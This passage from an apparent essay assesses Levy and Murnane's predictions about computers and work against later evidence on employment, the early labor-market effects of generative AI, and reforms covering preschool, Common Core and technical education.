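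Autor makes a stronger case than his critics on jobs but a weaker one on wages. Levy and Murnane are closer to the critics than their emphasis on computers suggests. They note that the top 1 percent of households received about 20 percent of income in the United States in 2010 and 8 percent in Sweden, though both countries had computers. They attribute part of the gap to political decisions. In a later release from the Economic Policy Institute, Mishel likewise blamed policies concerning globalization, collective bargaining, labor standards and unemployment, but he did not blame technology at all.

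### Projections for 2020 and the end of hollowing out

Levy and Murnane cited BLS projections as a sign that these trends would continue. The BLS expected total employment to grow by 14.3 percent between 2010 and 2020. It projected growth of 34.5 percent in healthcare support, 22 percent in computer and mathematical occupations, 10.3 percent in office support and 4.2 percent in production.

The projection for total employment was good until the pandemic. Handel puts employment at more than 152 million in November 2019, over 10 percent above its peak before the 2008 financial crisis. The projections for particular occupations were less accurate.

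The number of office support jobs fell, although it was officially projected to grow. Deming and colleagues found that office support's share of employment fell by 22 percent between 2012 and 2022. Total employment would have had to grow by 28 percent, roughly twice its actual growth, to keep the number of these jobs level. Computer occupations accounted for about 60 percent of the large rise in technical jobs. Levy and Murnane's theory correctly predicted the direction of both changes, but the official projections they used were too cautious.

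The theory held up less well for low-paid work. Deming and colleagues found that low-paid service work, including healthcare support, stopped gaining share of employment in the early 2010s. Between 2016 and 2022, the American labor market was no longer hollowing out, because low-paid occupations lost share along with middle-paid ones. Each group's share of employment fell by about two percentage points, while that of high-paid occupations rose by slightly more than four.

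Robots could not yet clean buildings, and Deming and colleagues think the more immediate cause was rising pay for low-wage workers in a tight labor market, which made their services more expensive. A job that is hard to automate is protected from machines, but employers won't necessarily want more people to do it.

Between 2013 and 2023, the number of retail sales workers fell by 850,000 while the economy added more than 19 million jobs. Online stores took over much of the work of Levy and Murnane's good salesperson without software that could read a customer's face. They let customers choose from a page, used software to recommend products, and needed more delivery drivers and warehouse staff.

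Deming and colleagues also compared the computer age with earlier periods by measuring "churn", the sum of the absolute changes in each occupation group's share of employment over a decade. The period from 1990 to 2017 had the least churn in almost 150 years, and 1940 to 1970 had the most, as Americans left farming and the railroads. The "tremendous dislocations" Levy and Murnane describe were painful for the people affected, but smaller than those earlier generations experienced.

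### AI and employment

*Generative AI at Work* (2023), the first large workplace study of generative AI, covered almost the same job as Anthony Ashton's. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,179 agents who gave technical support by chat for a software company. The company introduced an AI assistant to different agents at different times, so the economists could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. The assistant suggested replies, and the agents decided whether to use them.

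Agents with the assistant resolved 14 percent more problems per hour. The gain was 34 percent for new and low-skilled agents and close to zero for the most experienced. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the software had learned from the best agents' conversations and beginners picked up those agents' habits by using it.

Levy and Murnane were right that computers would complement this kind of work, but they expected the people who were good at it to gain most. In this case, the software narrowed the gap between good and poor communicators. Most of the agents were in the Philippines, so companies can move this work abroad even when the conversations don't follow a script.

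The number of agents a company employs depends on demand as well as productivity. If each agent handles more chats and the number of customers with problems stays the same, the company needs fewer agents. Deming and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was too early to see any direct effect of language models on employment.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found evidence of an effect on young workers in records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations after late 2022. There was no such fall among older workers in the same occupations. The economists suggest that AI replaces knowledge from books, which is most of what new graduates have, more easily than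 the tacit knowledge that comes with experience.

Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, which would also have hurt young programmers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen allowed for this by comparing workers within the same company, and the fall remained. That rules out a general slump at particular companies as the cause, but a company cutting costs may stop hiring juniors first for reasons unrelated to AI.

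Other studies have found little effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Workers reported saving about 3 percent of their time, but Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent on earnings or hours. The Budget Lab at Yale reported in October 2025 that the American mix of occupations was changing only slightly faster than when the internet spread.

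In March 2026, economists at the AI company Anthropic similarly found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among the workers most exposed to AI, but they did find tentative signs that employers had slowed their hiring of people aged 22 to 25 into exposed occupations.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Young people in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce, so a fall in their employment would barely change national figures. The Danish study would probably also miss much of this fall, because records of people who already have jobs don't include jobs that employers never offered. The best reading so far is that AI has not reduced employment overall but has probably made it harder to get a first job in some occupations. All of these studies cover models much weaker than those of late 2026, so they are a poor guide to how long this will remain true.

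## Foundational skills and the education recommendations

If the well-paid jobs left to people keep changing, workers must be able to learn a new job and continue learning once they have it. Levy and Murnane call the abilities this takes foundational skills, which include reading critically, using mathematics to solve problems, reasoning about cause and effect, and explaining things clearly in speech and writing.

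### How skills beget skills

The economist James Heckman's phrase "skills beget skills" means that what people can learn at one age depends on what they learned earlier. Levy and Murnane illustrate it with Arthur Edwards, the technician who passed on the story of the backward radiator fan. At 17 he could drive a car but didn't know how one worked. He later took repair classes at a community college because he owned a 15-year-old Ford van and couldn't afford a mechanic. After seeing a brochure that listed the median income of Michigan mechanics as $40,000, he decided to become one. He could learn from classes, technical bulletins and other technicians because he already read carefully and could follow a mathematical argument.

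Edwards is an odd choice, though, because he already had a bachelor's degree when he took the classes. We can't tell from his story how much of his preparation came from school and how much from college.

Ford's experience with fuel injection is better evidence. In the late 1970s, the company began replacing mechanical carburetors with computer-controlled fuel injection, and soon faced heavy warranty costs. Technicians who didn't understand the new system replaced one part after another, hoping something would work. Ford then required technicians to pass a training course before doing warranty repairs on the new system. Half of those who took it failed, many because they couldn't read well enough to understand the manuals. They had learned to fix carburetors by watching other mechanics, which didn't help them test electronic parts.

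Levy and Murnane see the same change in pay. In 1980, a man of about 40 with a bachelor's degree and no graduate study earned 26 percent more a week than one who had stopped at high school. By 2009, the gap was 84 percent. Among women, it grew from 42 percent in 1979 to 78 percent. The male high school graduate's pay fell by 12 percent after inflation, so the male college graduate's rose by nearly 30 percent. College graduates' gains therefore account for roughly two-thirds of the wider gap among men, and high school graduates' losses account for the rest.

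Levy and Murnane think employers pay for what people learn in college, but also treat a degree as a signal that someone has the foundational skills to learn a job quickly. If the signal matters a lot, sending more people to college will raise their pay by less than the current pay gap between people with and without degrees suggests, because a degree sets someone apart less when more people have one.

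The gap has since stopped widening. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco found in 2023 that the gap had been flat or falling in recent years, after decades of growth. BLS figures for 2024 put median weekly earnings for full-time workers with only a bachelor's degree at $1,543, 66 percent more than the $930 for high school graduates. The BLS figures cover men and women aged 25 and over, so they aren't directly comparable with the 84 percent.

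### Better schools and harder requirements

Levy and Murnane don't think American schools have got worse. They say that by 2013 most students had mastered foundational skills as people defined them 40 years earlier, such as reading well enough to follow directions. But less and less of the work left to people involved following directions. Literacy now also meant making sense of unfamiliar material and judging which few of several thousand search results were useful.

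Levy and Murnane measure these harder skills with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to a sample of students, which introduced more demanding questions in 1990. One asked eighth-graders whether, if three numbers add up to 173 and the smallest is 23, the largest could be 62. The other two numbers must add up to 150, so if one were 62, the other would be 88, which is larger. The arithmetic is easy, but students also had to explain their answer.

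Between 1992 and 2011, the share of eighth-graders who scored proficient or better on the NAEP rose from 29 to 34 percent in reading and, by Levy and Murnane's figures, from 15 to 35 percent in mathematics. The official tables list 15 percent for 1990 and 21 percent for 1992, so the gain in mathematics since 1992 was smaller than Levy and Murnane say, though still large. They attribute the difference between the subjects to children learning most of their mathematics at school but much of their vocabulary at home. Fewer than one in five students from low-income families were proficient in either subject. The NAEP sets "proficient" well above a basic ability to read, so these results don't mean that most eighth-graders couldn't read.

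Much of the progress has since disappeared. In 2024, the latest year with results, 30 percent of eighth-graders were proficient in reading and 28 percent in mathematics. Reading had fallen almost to its 1992 level and mathematics to its level in the early 2000s. The pandemic caused much of the decline, especially in mathematics, but scores had stopped rising several years before it. Levy and Murnane's defense of the schools was sound in 2013 but would be harder to make now.

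They also argue that family circumstances had made the schools' job harder. Adjusted for inflation, families in the top fifth of incomes spent an average of $3,700 a year on tutoring, summer camps and other enrichment in the early 1970s and $9,400 in 2005–06. Among children born in the early to mid-1960s, 36 percent of those from the richest quarter of families had a bachelor's degree by age 25, compared with 5 percent of those from the poorest quarter. Among children born in the early 1980s, the shares had risen to 54 and 9 percent.

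Levy and Murnane take their evidence on vocabulary from a study by the psychologists Betty Hart and Todd Risley. Between the ages of one and two, children of professionals heard their parents speak about 11 million words, and children in families on welfare heard about three million. Hart and Risley followed only 42 families, six of them on welfare, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

The main national response had been the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, which penalized schools if the share of students passing state tests didn't rise. It let each state choose its own tests and passing scores, which gave states a reason to make passing easy. Seventeen states set the score for proficiency in eighth-grade reading below even NAEP's "basic" score. Levy and Murnane conclude that the law had at best a modest positive effect on national test scores in some grades.

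Family background also matters more in some countries than in others. The correlation between a father's income and his son's is 0.09 in Denmark, 0.14 in Norway, 0.20 in the United Kingdom and 0.38 in the United States. A correlation of zero would mean that a father's income did not help predict his son's. Levy and Murnane attribute part of the difference to national institutions such as wage-setting, taxes, preschools and the safety net, as they do with the top 1 percent's share of income. They acknowledge that population, industry and culture differ too. The comparison also limits what they can expect from schools, because some of these institutions influence how much a given difference in skill affects a child's later income.

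### Preschool and family income

Levy and Murnane's first recommendation is to begin closing the gap between richer and poorer children before kindergarten. They wrote that good preschool programs could close much of this gap and that income support, such as the Earned Income Tax Credit for low-paid workers, also helped young children's achievement.

Some of the best evidence for preschool comes from Boston. Samuels (2013), in *Study Supports Prekindergarten Effectiveness in Boston Schools*, reported moderate to large gains in language and mathematics among 2,000 children in the city's program, with little difference by income. Such gains raise poor children's skills, but they don't narrow the gap with richer classmates if both groups gain equally.

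A later study by Guthrie Gray-Lobe, Parag Pathak and Christopher Walters followed an earlier group of Boston children into adulthood: over 4,000 who had applied to preschool between 1997 and 2003. The city had allocated places by lottery, so the researchers could compare winners with similar children who had lost. According to MIT News' *Study: Preschool gives a big boost to college attendance*, preschool raised the share who went to college straight after high school by 8.3 percentage points. It had no discernible effect on state test scores, but it reduced suspensions and absences, which Pathak thinks is the most likely reason for the rise in college attendance.

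The results in Tennessee were much worse. Durkin and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of a statewide pre-kindergarten program on children's achievement and behavior*, followed 2,990 children from low-income families who had applied to the state's program, which admitted some at random and wait-listed the rest. The admitted children scored lower than the wait-listed children on state tests from third through sixth grade, with the largest difference in sixth grade.

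Boston's results are a reason not to judge preschool by test scores alone. But discipline and attendance seem to explain Boston's success, and the Tennessee program had a negative effect on both. The Tennessee children may still do better as adults, but there is little reason to expect it.

Dale Farran, one of the Tennessee researchers, blames classrooms where teachers use a lot of negative control and emphasize letters, numbers and sounds (Heubeck and Vilcarino, 2026, *Does Pre-K Give Kids a Lasting Edge?*). Others blame the elementary schools that children attend later. In *Are Preschool Programs Becoming Less Effective?*, Whitaker, Burchinal and colleagues reject that explanation and point instead to changes in teaching and in what children outside the program do. In the 1960s, those children usually stayed at home, but today they may attend another program, so the benefit looks smaller.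 Greg Duncan, who co-wrote the paper, edited a book on inequality and schooling with Murnane.

Mikdash and Zhong (2026), in *Do State-Funded Pre-K Programs Improve Long-Run Outcomes?*, used the gradual spread of preschool across Texas to study more than 100,000 people. In districts that served both three- and four-year-olds, access to preschool raised earnings at age 27 by about $1,700 a year, or 4 percent. In districts that served mainly four-year-olds, it had no effect. Fewer than 9 percent of children enrolled at age three even where they could, so an extra year of preschool is unlikely to explain the difference. The successful districts were larger, more urban and much better funded, so funding may be part of the explanation. Levy and Murnane specified "high quality" preschool, and this evidence suggests that quality matters more than access.

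Their evidence on income has also weakened. Dahl and Lochner (2008), in *The Impact of Family Income on Child Achievement*, used expansions of the tax credit to estimate that an extra $1,000 of family income raised children's test scores by 6 percent of a standard deviation. In a comment on the paper, Lundstrom (2017) found a coding error that had inflated the estimate. Correcting it cut the estimate by 32 percent, to about 4 percent of a standard deviation. Dahl and Lochner accepted the correction in a 2017 reply and said their main finding still held.

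*The Effect of a Monthly Unconditional Cash Transfer on Children's Development* (Noble, Magnuson and colleagues, 2025) then tested cash directly in a randomized trial. The researchers gave 1,000 poor mothers either $333 or $20 a month, starting shortly after their child's birth. After four years, they found no significant effect on the children's language, self-control, social and emotional problems, or brain activity. The New Republic's *Cash Payments Were Never Meant to Be a Cure-All for Poor Americans* notes that both groups also received other government money, which probably reduced the difference between them.

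The two results conflict less than they appear to. The larger payment was about $3,750 a year more than the smaller one. At 4 percent of a standard deviation per $1,000, that would raise scores by about 15 percent of a standard deviation, an effect that a trial with around 900 children could easily miss. The tax credit also goes to working parents, and Dahl and Lochner studied school-age children. Income support clearly reduces hardship, but it is not a dependable way to close skill gaps before kindergarten.

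### The Common Core standards

The second recommendation was to keep the Common Core State Standards, a shared list of what students should master in English and mathematics at each grade. Forty-five states had adopted them by 2013. Levy and Murnane thought the Common Core gave more weight to foundational skills than most states' own standards did, and would make proficiency mean the same thing in Mississippi and Maine. They warned that tougher tests would produce lower scores and wider gaps, and that politicians would want to drop the standards as a result.

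New York's results soon proved Levy and Murnane right about scores. In August 2013, the state announced that only 31 percent of students had passed its new English tests, down from 55 percent a year earlier, and by 2015 about a fifth of students were refusing to take them. Levy and Murnane also foresaw the backlash, but they missed one of its main causes. Many conservatives objected mainly to what they saw as federal control of schools, because the Obama administration had rewarded states for adopting standards like the Common Core. Indiana withdrew from the Common Core in March 2014, a year before most states gave the new tests, and Oklahoma and South Carolina followed within months. In 2015, Congress replaced No Child Left Behind with a law that bars the federal government from pressing states to adopt the Common Core. Most states kept much of the standards' content, often under another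 name.

The standards did little for achievement. Mengli Song and colleagues, in *Did States' Adoption of More Rigorous Standards Lead to Improved Student Achievement?*, compared trends in NAEP scores between states from 1990 to 2017. Effects were generally small, and in fourth-grade reading they were negative. Bleiberg, in *Does the Common Core Have a Common Effect?*, used differences in when states put the standards into practice and found gains in mathematics but not reading. Chalkbeat's *Nearly a decade later, did the Common Core work?* (2019) explains that an early version of his study covered scores only through 2013 and left out states that later dropped the standards, which may account for the better result.

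Bleiberg found a large benefit for economically advantaged students and none for disadvantaged ones, so the standards may have widened the gap Levy and Murnane wanted to close. Arold and Shakeel found that the standards also lowered achievement in subjects they didn't cover, because teachers gave those subjects less attention. The drop was largest among underprivileged students. This is a particular problem for Levy and Murnane, who say reading well depends on background knowledge, much of which comes from other subjects.

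The movement did fix one fault of No Child Left Behind. According to Education Next's *Common Core Has Not Worked*, many states raised the scores they counted as proficient, although achievement did not improve. Parents got a more accurate account of what their children could do, but teachers still needed the new curricula and training that Levy and Murnane had called for.

### Career and technical education

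Levy and Murnane's third recommendation was to offer teenagers several routes to the same skills, including career and technical education, which teaches academic subjects alongside an occupation. They cited research finding that students in well-designed programs did at least as well on state tests as similar students in traditional programs.

Later research by the economist Shaun Dougherty and others mostly supports this. In *The Effects of Career and Technical Education*, Brunner, Dougherty and Ross (2023) studied Connecticut's technical high schools by comparing applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff, who should be otherwise similar. Young men who attended were 10 percentage points more likely to finish high school and later earned 32 percent more. They also had better attendance and test scores, and the industries they entered explained less than a third of the earnings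 gain, according to the working-paper version. The schools therefore seem to have taught general skills as well as trades, much as Levy and Murnane hoped. The researchers found little evidence of any effect on young women.

Adding a technical program to an ordinary school may do less. Yoon and Dougherty (2025), in *Does Expanding Access to High Quality Technical Education Induce Participation*, found that new programs in Massachusetts raised young workers' earnings a year after high school, but that the gains faded from age 23. An earlier Massachusetts study by Dougherty found higher graduation rates at technical schools, but it did not meet the evidence standards of a federal review, What Works Clearinghouse's *The Effect of Career and Technical Education on Human Capital Accumulation* (2024), because it hadn't established that the groups it compared were equivalent. The case for technical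 schools is good for young men in Connecticut and much less certain elsewhere. Chalkbeat's *One big upside of career and tech programs?* also warns that the skills taught in these programs may become obsolete.

### From what computers can't do to what schools should teach

The education researcher Justin Reich welcomed the report in an *Education Week* column in July 2013. He considered its account of computers central to the case for "21st century skills," the popular name for abilities such as problem-solving and communication, and thought schools should prepare students for the complex tasks computers did badly. Tankersley's *Washington Post* article *Have the Robots Come for the Middle Class?* (2013) gave more weight to the economy's failure to pass on these skills to poor and middle-class children.

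Reich's conclusion follows only if computers will still do those tasks badly when the students grow up. A child who started kindergarten in 2013 finished high school in 2026, when AI could already draft legal briefs and prove new theorems. Schools change slowly, and a list of what computers can't do is a poor basis for a curriculum that has to last 13 years.

Employers must also be willing to pay well for the work. Reich mentioned that a robot could take 20 minutes to fold a towel, but nobody wants schools to teach towel-folding, because nearly everyone can already do it. David Autor and Neil Thompson developed this point in *Expertise* (2025). Pay tends to rise when automation removes the easier tasks from an occupation, because fewer people can do what remains, and to fall when it removes the harder tasks, because more people can compete for the job. Pay for a skill therefore depends on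 how many people have it as well as on whether a computer can do the same work.

Pascual Restrepo, a labor economist at Yale, goes further in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). In his model of an economy where computers can do all the work that growth depends on, people may still have jobs, but their wages can't exceed the cost of the computing power needed to replace them. As computing got cheaper, education could then make people more productive without raising their pay much. Restrepo assumes that computers will become able to do all this work, and he doesn't say when.

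Other economists still see strong reasons to teach the basics. Eric Hanushek of Stanford's Hoover Institution argued in 2025 that the decline in test scores since 2013 would cost the average student about 8 percent of lifetime earnings. His estimate relies on past links between scores and pay, which AI could weaken. An experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), supports teaching the basics for reasons that depend less on future wages. They gave nearly a thousand Turkish high school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Compared with students who had no chatbot, those with an ordinary one did 48 percent better on practice problems but 17 percent worse on a later exam taken unaided. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. Evidently, students need to practice some things a computer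 can do for them in order to understand the subject, and without that understanding they will struggle to notice when the computer is wrong.

Levy and Murnane's argument is safer than Reich's because they recommend the skills people need for learning, not just skills that are hard to computerize. Ford's technicians failed because they couldn't learn a new technology, and workers will face that problem whichever tasks computers take over, as long as there are jobs to learn. The case for good preschools doesn't depend on computers' limits either, since fewer suspensions and more high school graduates are worth having in any economy. The same is true of the case for comparable standards, which parents can use to see whether their children are learning as much as children in other states.

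Levy and Murnane's argument about wages depends on the limits of what computers can do. They expect that as more people gain strong skills, fewer will have to compete for jobs such as healthcare support, and employers will have to pay more to fill them. This will happen only if there are enough better jobs for the newly skilled. If computers take many of those jobs, better-educated people will compete for the low-paid ones instead.
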